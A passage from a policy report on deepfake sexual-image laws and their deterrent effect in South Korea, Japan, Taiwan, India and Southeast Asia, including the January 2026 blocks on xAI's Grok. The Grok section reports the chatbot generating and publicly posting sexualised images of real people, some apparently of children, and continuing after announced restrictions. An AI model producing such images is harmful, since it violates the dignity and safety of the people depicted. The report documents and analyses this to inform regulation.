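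Of the 1,521 victims, 825 (54.2%) had also gone to the police. This share is high, but these people had already decided to seek official help, so it is weak evidence about victims in general. It also doesn't show how many offenders prosecutors charged under Article 319-4. Totals for the whole chapter of the Criminal Code would not give that number either, because the chapter also covers secret filming and the sharing of real images.

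### What each can serve as a comparison for

Japan can help test what a specific offence adds to older law, but not what happens without any law, because someone who shares a sexual deepfake there can still go to prison. Japan's published figures start in 2024, so they give no trend from before the Korean amendment. The annual total rose only from 110 in 2024 to 114 in 2025, but these figures cover only victims under 18, and they count consultations with police, which are not equivalent to Korean crime reports. The awareness campaign makes Japan a poor control for 2026.

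Taiwan's law is the better match for South Korea's before the 2024 amendment. Comparing the two could help separate the effect of having a deepfake offence from the effect of also punishing private makers and viewers. The Center's data are much too sparse for that comparison. Even if each of the 23 flagged addresses were an independent event, the number would often change by five from one year to the next by chance alone. They are probably not independent, since a single offender can post the same picture at several addresses.

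Taiwan's figures are more useful than Singapore's early results for judging removal systems, because they include the number of web addresses people reported and the removal rates for different types of site. The lower rates on pornographic sites matter most for deepfakes, since some of those sites have little reason to cooperate. A fair comparison with Singapore or Australia would also need the time each removal took and a separate rate for AI-made images.

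## Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and India: action against Grok in January 2026

Taiwan's Sexual Image Processing Center handles images one complaint at a time, after someone has posted them. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and India instead put pressure on one company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok was making sexual images of real people and posting them publicly.

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into his social network X. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok. Users could ask it in a public reply to alter someone's photo, and it posted the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a sexual image and publishing it had previously been separate steps, usually done with separate tools. They cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign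 group, that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the feature launched, including some of children.

### A month of notices, blocks and promises

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India sends X a notice with a 72-hour deadline |
| 3 and 8 January | Malaysia sends notices to X and xAI |
| 9 January | X limits image tools in Grok's public replies to paying users |
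| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces technical limits on editing images of real people |
| 15 and 16 January | The Philippines announces a block, then orders it |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
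| Late January | The European Union opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it is restoring access |

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told X to stop the creation and spread of illegal images at once, audit how Grok handles requests, and suspend or delete offenders' accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. The ministry mainly threatened X's safe harbour, the legal protection that shields a platform from liability for what its users post, and India never blocked Grok. LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok AI* reports that the notice also warned of criminal consequences for X's officers. By 11 January X had removed the images officials flagged and deleted 600 accounts, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok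 content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026).

X's first change, on 9 January, did little to calm other governments. DPR RI (2026), a research note for Indonesia's parliament, points out that people who didn't pay could still use similar editing features elsewhere on X and in Grok's own app. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it "insulting" to keep the service open to anyone who paid.

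### The terms of the three blocks

Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep their systems from containing, facilitating or spreading prohibited material. Legal Literacy's *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X* explains that the ministry can cut off access to a service that ignores a takedown order, or tell internet providers to do so. The regulation protects services from liability for users' posts if they moderate them and cooperate with the authorities. That protection makes more sense for a site that stores what people upload than for a chatbot that produces the picture itself.

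The ministry objected to Grok's design. Three days before the block, officials said they had initially found that Grok lacked adequate measures to stop people making pornography from real photos of Indonesians (ANTARA, the state news agency). When the ministry imposed the block, it demanded that X explain the harm Grok was causing, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026).

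The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the national regulator, acted mainly under section 233 of a 1998 communications law, which covers obscene and offensive material online. It had asked for effective technical safeguards and moderation. X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting bad images, and the regulator rejected them because they did not address the risks in how the tool worked, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia*. The objection is a good one, since users can only report an image after Grok has posted it.

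By 22 January the regulator had recorded only 17 complaints about Grok, including police reports and social media posts that tagged it. In the same position, Singapore's Online Safety Commission, which relies on complaints, might have had little basis to act.

The Philippine government announced its block on Grok hours after X promised technical limits, SpaceDaily reports. The government cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act, and officials also relied on a 2009 law against child pornography. SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026) reports that the communications department asked the telecoms regulator to cut off Grok within 24 hours. The department said it expected "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances" from X, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026).

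All three governments reopened access largely on the strength of assurances. The table sets out what they received.

| Country | Length of block | What X or xAI promised | Form of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 22 days | Stronger technical protection, limits on some features, stricter internal rules, a procedure for incidents | Official letter to the minister |
| Malaysia | 12 days | Safeguards were already in place | Statements at a meeting on 21 January |
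| Philippines | 5 days | No more content manipulation, no pornographic material | Pledge that the cybercrime agency made public |

X's promise to Indonesia is the only one of the three that officials clearly described as written. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* lists its four steps, none of which sets a measurable target, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that Grok may carry out. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) reports that the ministry said it would keep testing X's claims and would block Grok again if it found violations. That threat gives the letter some force, but officials would have to decide for themselves what counted as failure.

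Wong (2026), in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, reports that the Malaysian regulator accepted X's explanations and what it called initial confirmations, subject to monitoring. A day earlier, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, had told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make explicit images, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

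xAI made its broadest pledge to the Philippines. It promised to disable any image feature that could be used to make deepfakes, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Before holding the formal meeting to settle the terms, the country's cybercrime agency announced that it would lift the block. One of its officials later said that the agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

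### What a block could achieve

The blocks were weak barriers. Malaysia blocked Grok but not X, according to the national news agency, Bernama (2026), so Malaysians could still see images that Grok had already posted. BitPinas found that the Philippine block covered Grok's own site but left Grok available on X, although some users of X's mobile app also had trouble connecting. In general, determined users can get round national blocks. A block in Indonesia also could not stop someone in another country from altering an Indonesian woman's photo.

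The blocks may have mattered mainly as a threat. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all blocked sites before, over pornography, gambling or illegal sales. In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that this experience explains how quickly they acted better than religious conservatism does, since other conservative societies did not act. She also warns that uncoordinated bans could push harmful content into less regulated places.

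A company can end a block by making a promise, and each government had reasons to accept one. Millions of people use X for ordinary purposes, and a long dispute over one feature burdens a regulator with limited means of checking what X has done. X had more to lose from a longer block, but Indonesia's 22-day block brought only a somewhat more formal promise than the Philippines' five-day block.

Britain could threaten much more. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw their services, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. When X announced its limits in mid-January, Ofcom welcomed them but kept its investigation open (Ofcom (2026)). SunStar's report lists Britain and the European Union among the places that had banned Grok, but regulators there had opened investigations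 instead.

Other governments in the region also did not block Grok. Japanese officials investigated under the national AI law. South Korea could already prosecute users under its 2024 amendment. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, responded with the measure that the Senate left in place.

### Sexual images on Grok after the limits

Fontana and colleagues collected conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after all three countries had restored access. X had refused their request for research data under European law, so they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times each day and recorded the most recent ones, about 20 per check. This gives roughly a random sample of what Grok was posting.

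| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok posted an image | 51,477 |
| Images still available to analyse | 50,041 |
| An AI model flagged as synthetic sexual imagery | 2,643 |
| A human reviewer confirmed | 1,526 |

The AI model used each conversation's text and pictures to classify whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person, and whether Grok had complied. One researcher then checked every conversation the model flagged. The study used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to see the images.

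The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the conversations in which Grok posted an image. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. Neither figure shows how many of the people pictured consented, because a user can lie about who is in a photo, and someone who writes about another person may have that person's permission.

The real share could be higher. To test the model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. The model found about 98% of the true cases in that sample, which suggests that it missed roughly one among the 100 it had not flagged. If 1% of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations in the full dataset were also missed cases, the study overlooked about 470, and the share rises to 4%. One miss is too few to support a precise correction, but it makes 3% look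 more like a lower bound than a central estimate. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could also raise the figure if X had deleted the worst images.

About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. The study classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but that figure is much less reliable because the model assigned the right public role to only 52% of targets in a test, often confusing private people with online content creators. It almost always identified gender correctly.

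The conversations also show where X's safeguards failed. FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* quotes X's statement of 14 January that it had stopped Grok's account worldwide from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Yet about 80 of the confirmed conversations (5.2%) involved a request for swimwear. Requests to make clothing more revealing appeared in 60.4%, and requests to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42.2%. These categories overlap, and many of the pictures did not show nudity. A filter that detects only nudity would miss those pictures, and some might fall outside Singapore's definition of an intimate image.

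Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, about 34 each in five weeks. The 170 users with more than one case were 20% of the offenders but accounted for 56% of the cases. Deleting accounts, as India demanded, could therefore remove a lot of the abuse if X chose the right accounts and the users did not return. X may also be able to identify these users from their payments if it still limited Grok's image tools to subscribers.

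### What caused the changes at X

The study cannot show whether sexual images became more or less common after X's restrictions, because Fontana and colleagues started collecting data more than a month after the second set of limits and have no earlier data for comparison. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with a peak just above 6%, and never fell to zero for long. This is good evidence that the limits did not end the abuse.

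The estimate of millions of images from the first weeks can't serve as a baseline because it counts images, while the study reports a percentage of conversations. If Grok had posted a million pictures a week before the limits and 100,000 afterwards, with 3% of them sexual in both periods, the percentage would be unchanged, but the number of sexual images would have fallen from 30,000 to 3,000. The sample also covers only conversations in which Grok posted a picture, so it excludes requests that Grok refused and can't measure how often the safeguards worked.

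The study also cannot separate the effects of the three blocks from those of X's own changes or pressure in Europe. It began after all the blocks had ended and does not compare users in the blocking countries with users elsewhere, and X's main limits applied worldwide.

X restricted its image tools to paying users on 9 January, the day before the first block, so no block can have caused that step directly, although complaints from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Europe may have contributed. X announced its technical limits on 14 January, after two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had started its investigation and criticism had grown elsewhere. An investigation in California also began around then. Any of these could have been the deciding factor, or X could already have been working on the limits. The Philippine block came after the announcement, so it can only have influenced later promises.

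A better study would have counted Grok's images every day from December and recorded where the users were. That would show whether abuse fell on 9 January, on 14 January or when each block began. But comparing countries could still mislead. If Indonesia's block persuaded X to change Grok everywhere, abuse would fall as much in Thailand as in Indonesia, and a difference-in-differences comparison would find no effect even though the block had worked. Only evidence of how X made its decisions, such as internal messages obtained by an investigator, could show which pressure led X to change Grok.

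The pledges are also hard for outsiders to test. Grok went on editing photos of real people on X in February and March, which conflicts with the Philippine pledge if that pledge applied worldwide. But X had said that it would restrict some features according to local law, so Grok may have behaved differently in the Philippines, and the study does not give results by country. A limit that applied only to users in the Philippines would not stop foreign users from altering a Filipina's photo.

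### India's rules on labels and rapid removal

After its notice to X, India's ministry published rules for all platforms on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. They apply to AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio that look or sound real. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company offering tools to make or share such material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from producing anything illegal. Prohibited material includes intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material, and material that is merely obscene, vulgar or sexually explicit, so the rules can cover an AI-made picture of a consenting adult.

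Other synthetic material must carry a prominent label and permanent metadata (information stored in the file), with an identifier for the tool that made it where technically possible. The identifier could help investigators trace an image to the service that made it, but nudify services have a strong incentive to leave it out. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check their answers.

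| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a government or court order to remove material | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate images shared without consent | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve ordinary user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit, which Aryan reported in the *Business Standard*, is a third as long as Singapore's shortest deadline for large platforms. A platform that misses it risks losing its safe harbour. Each platform must also warn users that it may disclose an offender's identity to the victim. According to IANS' *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), the government confirmed in August that the three-hour and two-hour limits were in force and described a central portal for sending removal notices. The government gave no figures for how often platforms meet the deadlines.

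The ministry had published a draft of these rules in October 2025, two months before xAI added image editing to Grok. The draft dealt mainly with labels, which would have had to cover at least 10% of a picture. The duty to prevent illegal images and the shorter deadlines appeared only in the final version. The Grok scandal may explain these additions, but the ministry had also spent months consulting industry, which asked for narrower rules and got some exemptions for routine editing.

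Three hours leaves a company little time to judge whether an order is lawful, and it keeps its safe harbour even if it removes too much. Litigants are already challenging a requirement in the wider intermediary rules to block content automatically. LiveLaw, a legal news site, petitioned the Delhi High Court after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings in India, and on 19 November the court asked for responses (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing sued two ministries and Meta, Instagram's owner. In the petition, the official called Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression" (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*).

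Neither case is about sexual images, and the judges could strike down automatic blocking for political posts but keep the two-hour limit. Automated systems can find copies of an intimate image that a victim has reported more easily than they can decide whether a video of a politician is illegal.

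## Deterrence across the cases compared

Each government in the region counts something different, and few can compare the periods before and after a change in the law. The table gives the most useful measure for each regime.

| Regime | What it punishes or restricts | When it changed | Best outcome measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making, sharing, keeping and viewing | October 2024 | Police reports and KCSC items | First year: reports up, items down. 2026: police say offences fell, items up |
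| Australia, people | Sharing | September 2024 | Complaints to eSafety about intimate images | Down 17% in 2024–25, then up |
| Australia, services | Nudify services without safeguards or age checks | From September 2025 | Australian visits to all such services | No published total |
| Singapore | Ignoring a direction to remove an image | June 2026 | Time from report to removal | No published figure |
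| Japan | Sharing, under older laws | No new national offence | Police cases with victims under 18 | Level in 2025, doubled in early 2026 |
| Taiwan | Making in order to share, and sharing | February 2023 | Web addresses flagged as deepfakes | 23 in 2025, too few for a trend |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Access to Grok | January 2026 | Sexual share of Grok's image conversations | About 3% afterwards, unknown before |
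| India | Slow removal by platforms | February 2026 | Share of removals on time | No published figure |

Only South Korea, Australia and Japan have figures for more than one period. Australia's figures can't be used to estimate what would have happened in South Korea without a new offence, because they include many complaints about extortion with real pictures and Australia's own law changed six weeks before South Korea's. That leaves Japan as the comparison.

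### A difference-in-differences estimate for South Korea and Japan

Japan's series starts in 2024 and the Korean amendment took effect that October, so the natural comparison is 2024 with 2025. The KCSC counts thousands of items and Japanese police count about a hundred cases, so subtracting one change in numbers from the other would be meaningless. Ratios work better:

- South Korea, KCSC items: 15,808 ÷ 23,109 = 0.684
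- Japan, police cases: 114 ÷ 110 = 1.036
- South Korea relative to Japan: 0.684 ÷ 1.036 = 0.66

On this estimate, the KCSC found 34% less material in 2025, the law's first full year, than it would have if its count had followed Japan's. But the other two Korean counts show the opposite.

| Korean measure | Change in South Korea | Change relative to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| KCSC items, 2024 to 2025 | −32% | −34% |
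| Victim centre's synthesis and editing cases, 2024 to 2025 | +17% | +13% |
| Police reports per day, January to 25 October 2024 against November 2024 to October 2025 | +32% | +27% |

The Korean law looks even more effective when 2026 data are included. The KCSC handled 13% more items a month from January to August 2026 than in 2024, while Japan's monthly cases in the first half of 2026 were 124% above their 2024 average, so the Korean count halved relative to Japan's.

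However, both monthly counts rose from 2025 to 2026, by 65% in South Korea and 116% in Japan, although only South Korea had changed its law. A shared cause, such as better image tools, is the most likely explanation, because counts have also risen far from either country. The IWF, Britain's hotline for child sexual abuse material, found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites an earlier rise in the United States, where the national child protection hotline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

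Korean pupils were already using these tools widely in 2024. If Japanese pupils took them up a year or two later, Japan's doubling in 2026 is the same surge South Korea had earlier, and under this method the difference in timing would look like an effect of the Korean law.

More fundamentally, the estimate compares counts of different things. Japan's cases involve only victims under 18, while the KCSC's items include fake videos of Korean celebrities, some of them made abroad. The closest Korean match to Japan's 114 cases is the 274 cases of child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake or similar technology that police recorded in the year to October 2025. Without an earlier figure on the same definition, though, the change in Korean cases can't be calculated.

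The two countries' earlier trends also can't be compared, because Japan has only one annual figure from before 2025. In South Korea, the scandal happened in that same year, so almost any count would tend to fall afterwards. From 2023 to 2025, however, the KCSC's count more than doubled. Two yearly counts of about 110 will also typically differ by 15 or so by chance alone. The estimate therefore can't show whether the Korean law reduced offending, or by how much.

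### What people report in surveys

A mid-2023 poll asked 16,693 adults in ten countries about deepfake pornography videos, giving evidence that doesn't depend on police records. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports those answers. Perpetration here means making, sharing or threatening to share such a video. Umbach and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the same poll, not a second round, to measure every kind of image-based abuse since the age of 18. The second column follows the 2024 paper's account of the law at the time.

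| Country | Law covering sexual deepfakes in mid-2023 | Deepfake video: victims | Deepfake video: perpetrators | Any image-based abuse: victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Some states, plus a civil scheme | 3.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% |
| South Korea | Yes | 3.1% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| United States | Four states | 2.3% | 2.6% | 24.2% |
| Mexico | None | 2.9% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| France | None | 1.6% | 1.1% | 16.7% |
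| Spain | None | 1.4% | 0.8% | 18.7% |
| Denmark | None | 1.0% | 0.7% | 17.6% |
| Netherlands | None | 1.0% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Poland | None | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Belgium | None | 0.7% | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| All ten, weighted by population | | 2.2% | 1.8% | 22.6% |

The unweighted average victimization rate is 3.0% in the three countries with at least some deepfake laws and 1.4% in the other seven. The data show only that having a law in 2023 did not guarantee a low rate, which is a weaker claim than Umbach and colleagues' conclusion that such laws are inadequate to deter people.

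A higher rate of reported victimization in a country with a law does not necessarily mean that the law failed to deter. The survey questions covered everything since the respondent turned 18, so a woman whose ex-boyfriend made a video of her in 2018 still counts as a victim in 2023, regardless of any effect of South Korea's 2020 law. Governments are also more likely to legislate where the problem is already serious, and victims may be more likely to find out where deepfakes are discussed more.

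The paper also says that South Korea could imprison people for up to three years for merely viewing non-consensual intimate images. In 2023 that offence covered secretly filmed images but not deepfakes. The survey therefore tested the narrower law, and its results don't measure the effect of the 2024 amendment.

South Korea and Australia had similar shares of victims, but the share of people who admitted to being perpetrators was half as large in South Korea. This could be a sign that South Korea's law deters people. Sampling error could account for some of the difference, though, since the margins of error overlap slightly (0.7% to 1.8% for South Korea and 1.6% to 3.3% for Australia). A criminal offence may also make people less willing to confess in a questionnaire. Surveys of perpetrators are therefore likely to make strict laws look more effective than they are, which is a good reason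 to rely on surveys of victims.

Rates on the broader measure differ little between European countries. The 2025 paper lists Poland, the Netherlands and Denmark as lacking laws on image-based abuse, and their rates range from 13.6% to 17.6%. Rates in Belgium, France and Spain, which had existing or pending laws, range from 15.9% to 18.7%.

No newer survey repeats the 2023 questions in the same countries. A study led by RMIT University surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7.7% of the Australians had experienced AI-made image abuse since turning 18. That is about double the 3.7% found in 2023, but the new study counted pictures as well as videos.

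*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2019 study in which 14.1% of people in Britain, New Zealand and Australia had experienced abuse with any digitally altered image. The new study's figure is 7%. The difference probably comes largely from how the questions were worded, since it is hard to believe that such abuse halved while AI image tools became widely available.

The Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an Australian MP's website, at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. The share who were victims themselves is lower, because this figure also counts teenagers who only had a friend who was a victim.

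For *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Shultz searched 160 websites in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union, a method that doesn't depend on police records or on victims knowing what happened. He found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Members from countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement.

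Shultz's result is weak evidence about deterrence because it measures how much material exists, not how quickly people add to it. Italy's offence dates only from October 2025, so many of the images may be older than the law, and the people who made them may live elsewhere. Enforcement against websites did have a visible effect. Shortly before Shultz published, prosecutors in New York seized eight sites, which ended the exposure of 19 members.

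### Certainty, severity and young offenders

A threat of punishment deters only people who know about it and believe it applies to them. In the 2023 poll, 3.0% of South Korean adults were quite familiar with deepfake pornography and another 26.6% knew a little about it. Most were therefore probably unaware of the 2020 offence, which had been in force for three years and carried up to five years in prison. The 2024 amendment had a much better chance of deterring people, because it came with months of news coverage and arrests of pupils.

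Knowing the law may not be enough to deter teenagers. Korean police and the Gyeonggi researchers disagree about whether young offenders realise how serious their acts are, but both could be right if pupils know the rule and don't think it covers their own pictures. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes 2026 research by Umbach, Henry and others that found this attitude, though the research relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

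A boy who thinks he is sharing a joke doesn't weigh five years in prison against seven. He may consider whether the girl will find out, whether anyone in the chat will tell a teacher, and what his parents would do. These are all worries about being caught, which fits Nagin's findings on the certainty of apprehension and on Florida's 18-year-olds.

Speed may matter for the same reason. A school committee can move a pupil to another school within weeks, whereas the first Australian sentence under the 2024 offence came 20 months after the offending stopped. Pupils are more likely to connect a punishment with the act if they still remember the act and know the classmate who was moved.

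Removal systems could also make punishment more certain, though governments usually justify them as help for victims. Among people in the 2023 poll who had formally reported image-based abuse, 36.3% wanted the imagery taken down and 32.5% wanted the perpetrator punished, with some choosing both. A reliable removal service gives victims who want imagery taken down a reason to report it. If the service passes evidence to police with the victim's agreement, more offenders risk punishment.

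### Does education work?

Umbach and colleagues recommend education aimed especially at boys and men, because men in their poll took these acts less seriously than women did. That is a sensible guess about whom to teach, but they did not test any lessons. The 2025 paper points out that most European countries start relationships and sexuality education early and have lower rates of image-based abuse than Mexico or the United States. Australia weakens the argument, because almost a quarter of its adults reported abuse even though its schools teach consent from the first year to Year 10. However, many of those adults left school before the lessons began.

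Japan's ministry sent its material on sexual deepfakes to schools across the country in March 2026. A nationwide start reaches pupils quickly but leaves no schools for comparison, and police cases were already rising for other reasons. Sending the material to half the schools in the first year and the rest in the second would have been a better test of its effect.

Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 4% of pupils become victims in a year, the rate UNICEF found in the worst-affected countries it surveyed, and the lessons reduce that to 3%. Researchers would need about 5,300 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because one offender can target many girls in the same school. Without such a trial, the case for lessons rests on their low cost and the attitudes they address.

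### The case that the laws deter

The best evidence of deterrence comes from South Korea in 2025. The KCSC found almost a third less material than in 2024, and the number of teenage suspects identified each day fell by about a fifth. Meanwhile, image tools were improving everywhere, and Australian complaints about altered images of children doubled in the 18 months to June 2025. In 2026 South Korean police reported a further decline in offences, while cases in Japan doubled. Deterrence is also plausible because police solve most reported cases and pupils hear when a classmate is caught.

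Companies also respond to credible threats, as the nudify services did when they withdrew from Australia. A regulator can make enforcement against a business close to certain because the business can be identified and has a supplier and income to lose.

Deterrence can have a large effect without reaching everyone, because a few people make many of the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 items of synthetic sexual imagery over 41 days from one forum where users ask strangers to make images. Only 22.6% of requests received a response, and many of those responses came from a small group of active providers. Deterring or arresting those providers would leave more requests unanswered.

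### The case that they do not

The KCSC's count rose twelvefold between 2021 and 2024, although South Korea already had a deepfake offence. After the amendment, police reports settled at twice their level before the scandal, and the KCSC's count was rising again by 2026. The apparent success of 2025 may only be a return from an unusually high peak.

The abuse may also have moved out of sight. Cha and colleagues quote an activist from ReSET, a group that has tracked sexual exploitation on Telegram since 2019, who warned that offenders were "likely still active on overseas platforms". In January 2025, three months into the new law, news outlets reported on a Telegram group with more than 200 members making sexual deepfakes of teenagers.

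Evidence from the United States is similar. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose study found displacement in 2025, also saw no sign that the websites they followed were removing images. They conclude that "awareness exists, but deterrence does not" for many users. They compare this with what happened after two American laws against online sex trafficking were passed in 2018. Two big advertising platforms shut, but within months sex advertisements had increased and more people were visiting offshore sites.

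When nudify services withdraw from a country, this affects only the people who depend on such services. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that openly available models produced most of the images it examined, and that most targets were private individuals. Three of the services that left Australia have since reopened there.

These laws may deter some offenders and not others. The evidence for deterrence comes mostly from pupils whose victims can name them and companies that regulators can find, while the evidence against it comes mostly from anonymous forums, foreign websites and users of downloaded models. If this difference is real, South Korea's law should have reduced abuse by classmates and colleagues more than abuse by strangers. Police could check this, because they often know how an offender and a victim are connected.

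### Data that would settle it

Repeated surveys of victims are the most important missing evidence. Umbach and colleagues suggest adding questions to large existing surveys, such as Australia's Personal Safety Survey, so that researchers can see what happens when laws change. The questions should cover the past 12 months, because the share of people victimized at any point in adulthood changes little after a new law. The surveys should also include under-18s, whom the ten-country poll left out.

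The 2023 sample of 1,641 people in South Korea was too small to detect a moderate effect. In the sample, 3.1% had been victims of a deepfake video, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 2.3% to 4.0%. Detecting a fall from 3.1% to 2.3% would take about 6,400 people in each survey round. A past-year rate would be lower and would need an even larger sample.

Police could publish a record of each offence without naming anyone. Each record would give the month of the offence, the month of the report, the victim's age group, the relationship between offender and victim, and the paragraph of the law that applied. Distribution was a crime both before and after October 2024, so its counts are the fairest to compare. Counting only offences that victims reported within six months of the offence would keep recent months from appearing to have fewer offences because some had not yet been reported.

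Comparing places whose laws took effect on different dates would help control for shared causes such as better tools. A sound estimate would also need checks like those Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used. They had about 25 weeks of data from before the American vote, enough to check that their comparison group followed the same path. They then ran placebo tests, pretending that the vote had affected each of a website's other sections in turn. On one site, the section for synthetic sexual imagery diverged from its expected path more than any of the other 26, which would happen by chance about once in 27 times.

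Comparing South Korea with seven other countries can provide only weak evidence. Even if South Korea showed the largest change of the eight, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. Comparing several places that change their laws on different dates is more informative, and Australia is the closest example. Its states have the same federal offence, regulator and tools, but they have criminalised making these images at different times, and in 2024 Queensland's offence covered only sharing.

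Suppose three of Australia's eight main states and territories had a creation offence and the other five did not. If the offence had no effect, and every group of three was equally likely to have the largest falls in complaints, the chance that those three would have them is one in 56, because there are 56 possible groups. For this test, eSafety would need to publish its complaints about AI-made images by month and by the victim's state or territory.

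## Regulating outputs, services or models

Comparing Australian states could show whether making it an offence to create AI-made sexual images reduces abuse, but not whether governments would achieve more by regulating the tools. With many other harms from AI, governments face the same choice between punishing people for what they do with a system and setting rules for the companies that build and offer it.

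### Punishing harm or preventing it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by the American economist Steven Shavell, compares two ways of controlling a risky activity. Under liability, people decide for themselves how careful to be and pay for any harm they cause. Under regulation, they must meet a safety standard set in advance. Liability works worse than regulation if officials know more about the risk than the person taking it, or if that person can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to face a claim. Either method can cost less to administer.

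Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) combines the problems of payment and detection in one expression. Someone who spends x on care has a chance p(x) of causing harm h. Society wants him to minimise x + p(x)·h. Under liability he minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that he faces a claim and y is everything he owns. Suppose the harm is $100,000, the chance of a claim is 10%, and he owns $20,000. He can expect to pay $2,000 for causing the harm, so he is only as careful as he would be if it were 2% of its real size.

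Shavell built the model for accidents, whereas a man who makes a sexual image of a colleague does so on purpose. The model fits companies better, because even if xAI did not want Grok to undress any particular woman, it could choose how much to spend on preventing it. Criminal law also changes how the model applies to individuals, because prison can deter someone who owns nothing.

Whether lawmakers understand the risk better than those they regulate depends on whom the law targets. A teenager who treats these images as entertainment probably underestimates the harm, which favours rules made by people who understand it better. But a company often knows more than officials do. Malaysia's regulator had only 17 complaints about Grok as evidence, while xAI could check everything Grok had posted. This is a reason to hold companies responsible for results rather than write detailed technical rules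 for them.

An Australian court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, but he said he had no money. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists several responses when offenders cannot pay, including criminal liability, safety regulation, and making someone with some control over the offender pay instead. Singapore's law uses a version of the last response by letting victims sue a platform that does not respond reasonably to their notice.

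Offenders also often escape detection. South Korea's victim centre recorded 3,088 cases in 2025 with an unidentified perpetrator. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to the harm divided by the chance of a claim. In the example above, that means $1 million, which makes no difference to a man who can pay only $20,000.

Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But they cost nothing until someone is harmed, while regulators have to check safe companies too. That advantage is largest when accidents are rare, so it is small here, because the KCSC handled more than 17,000 items in the first eight months of 2026. By contrast, eSafety needed formal action against only three companies before the seven most-used nudify services in Australia withdrew or took steps to comply.

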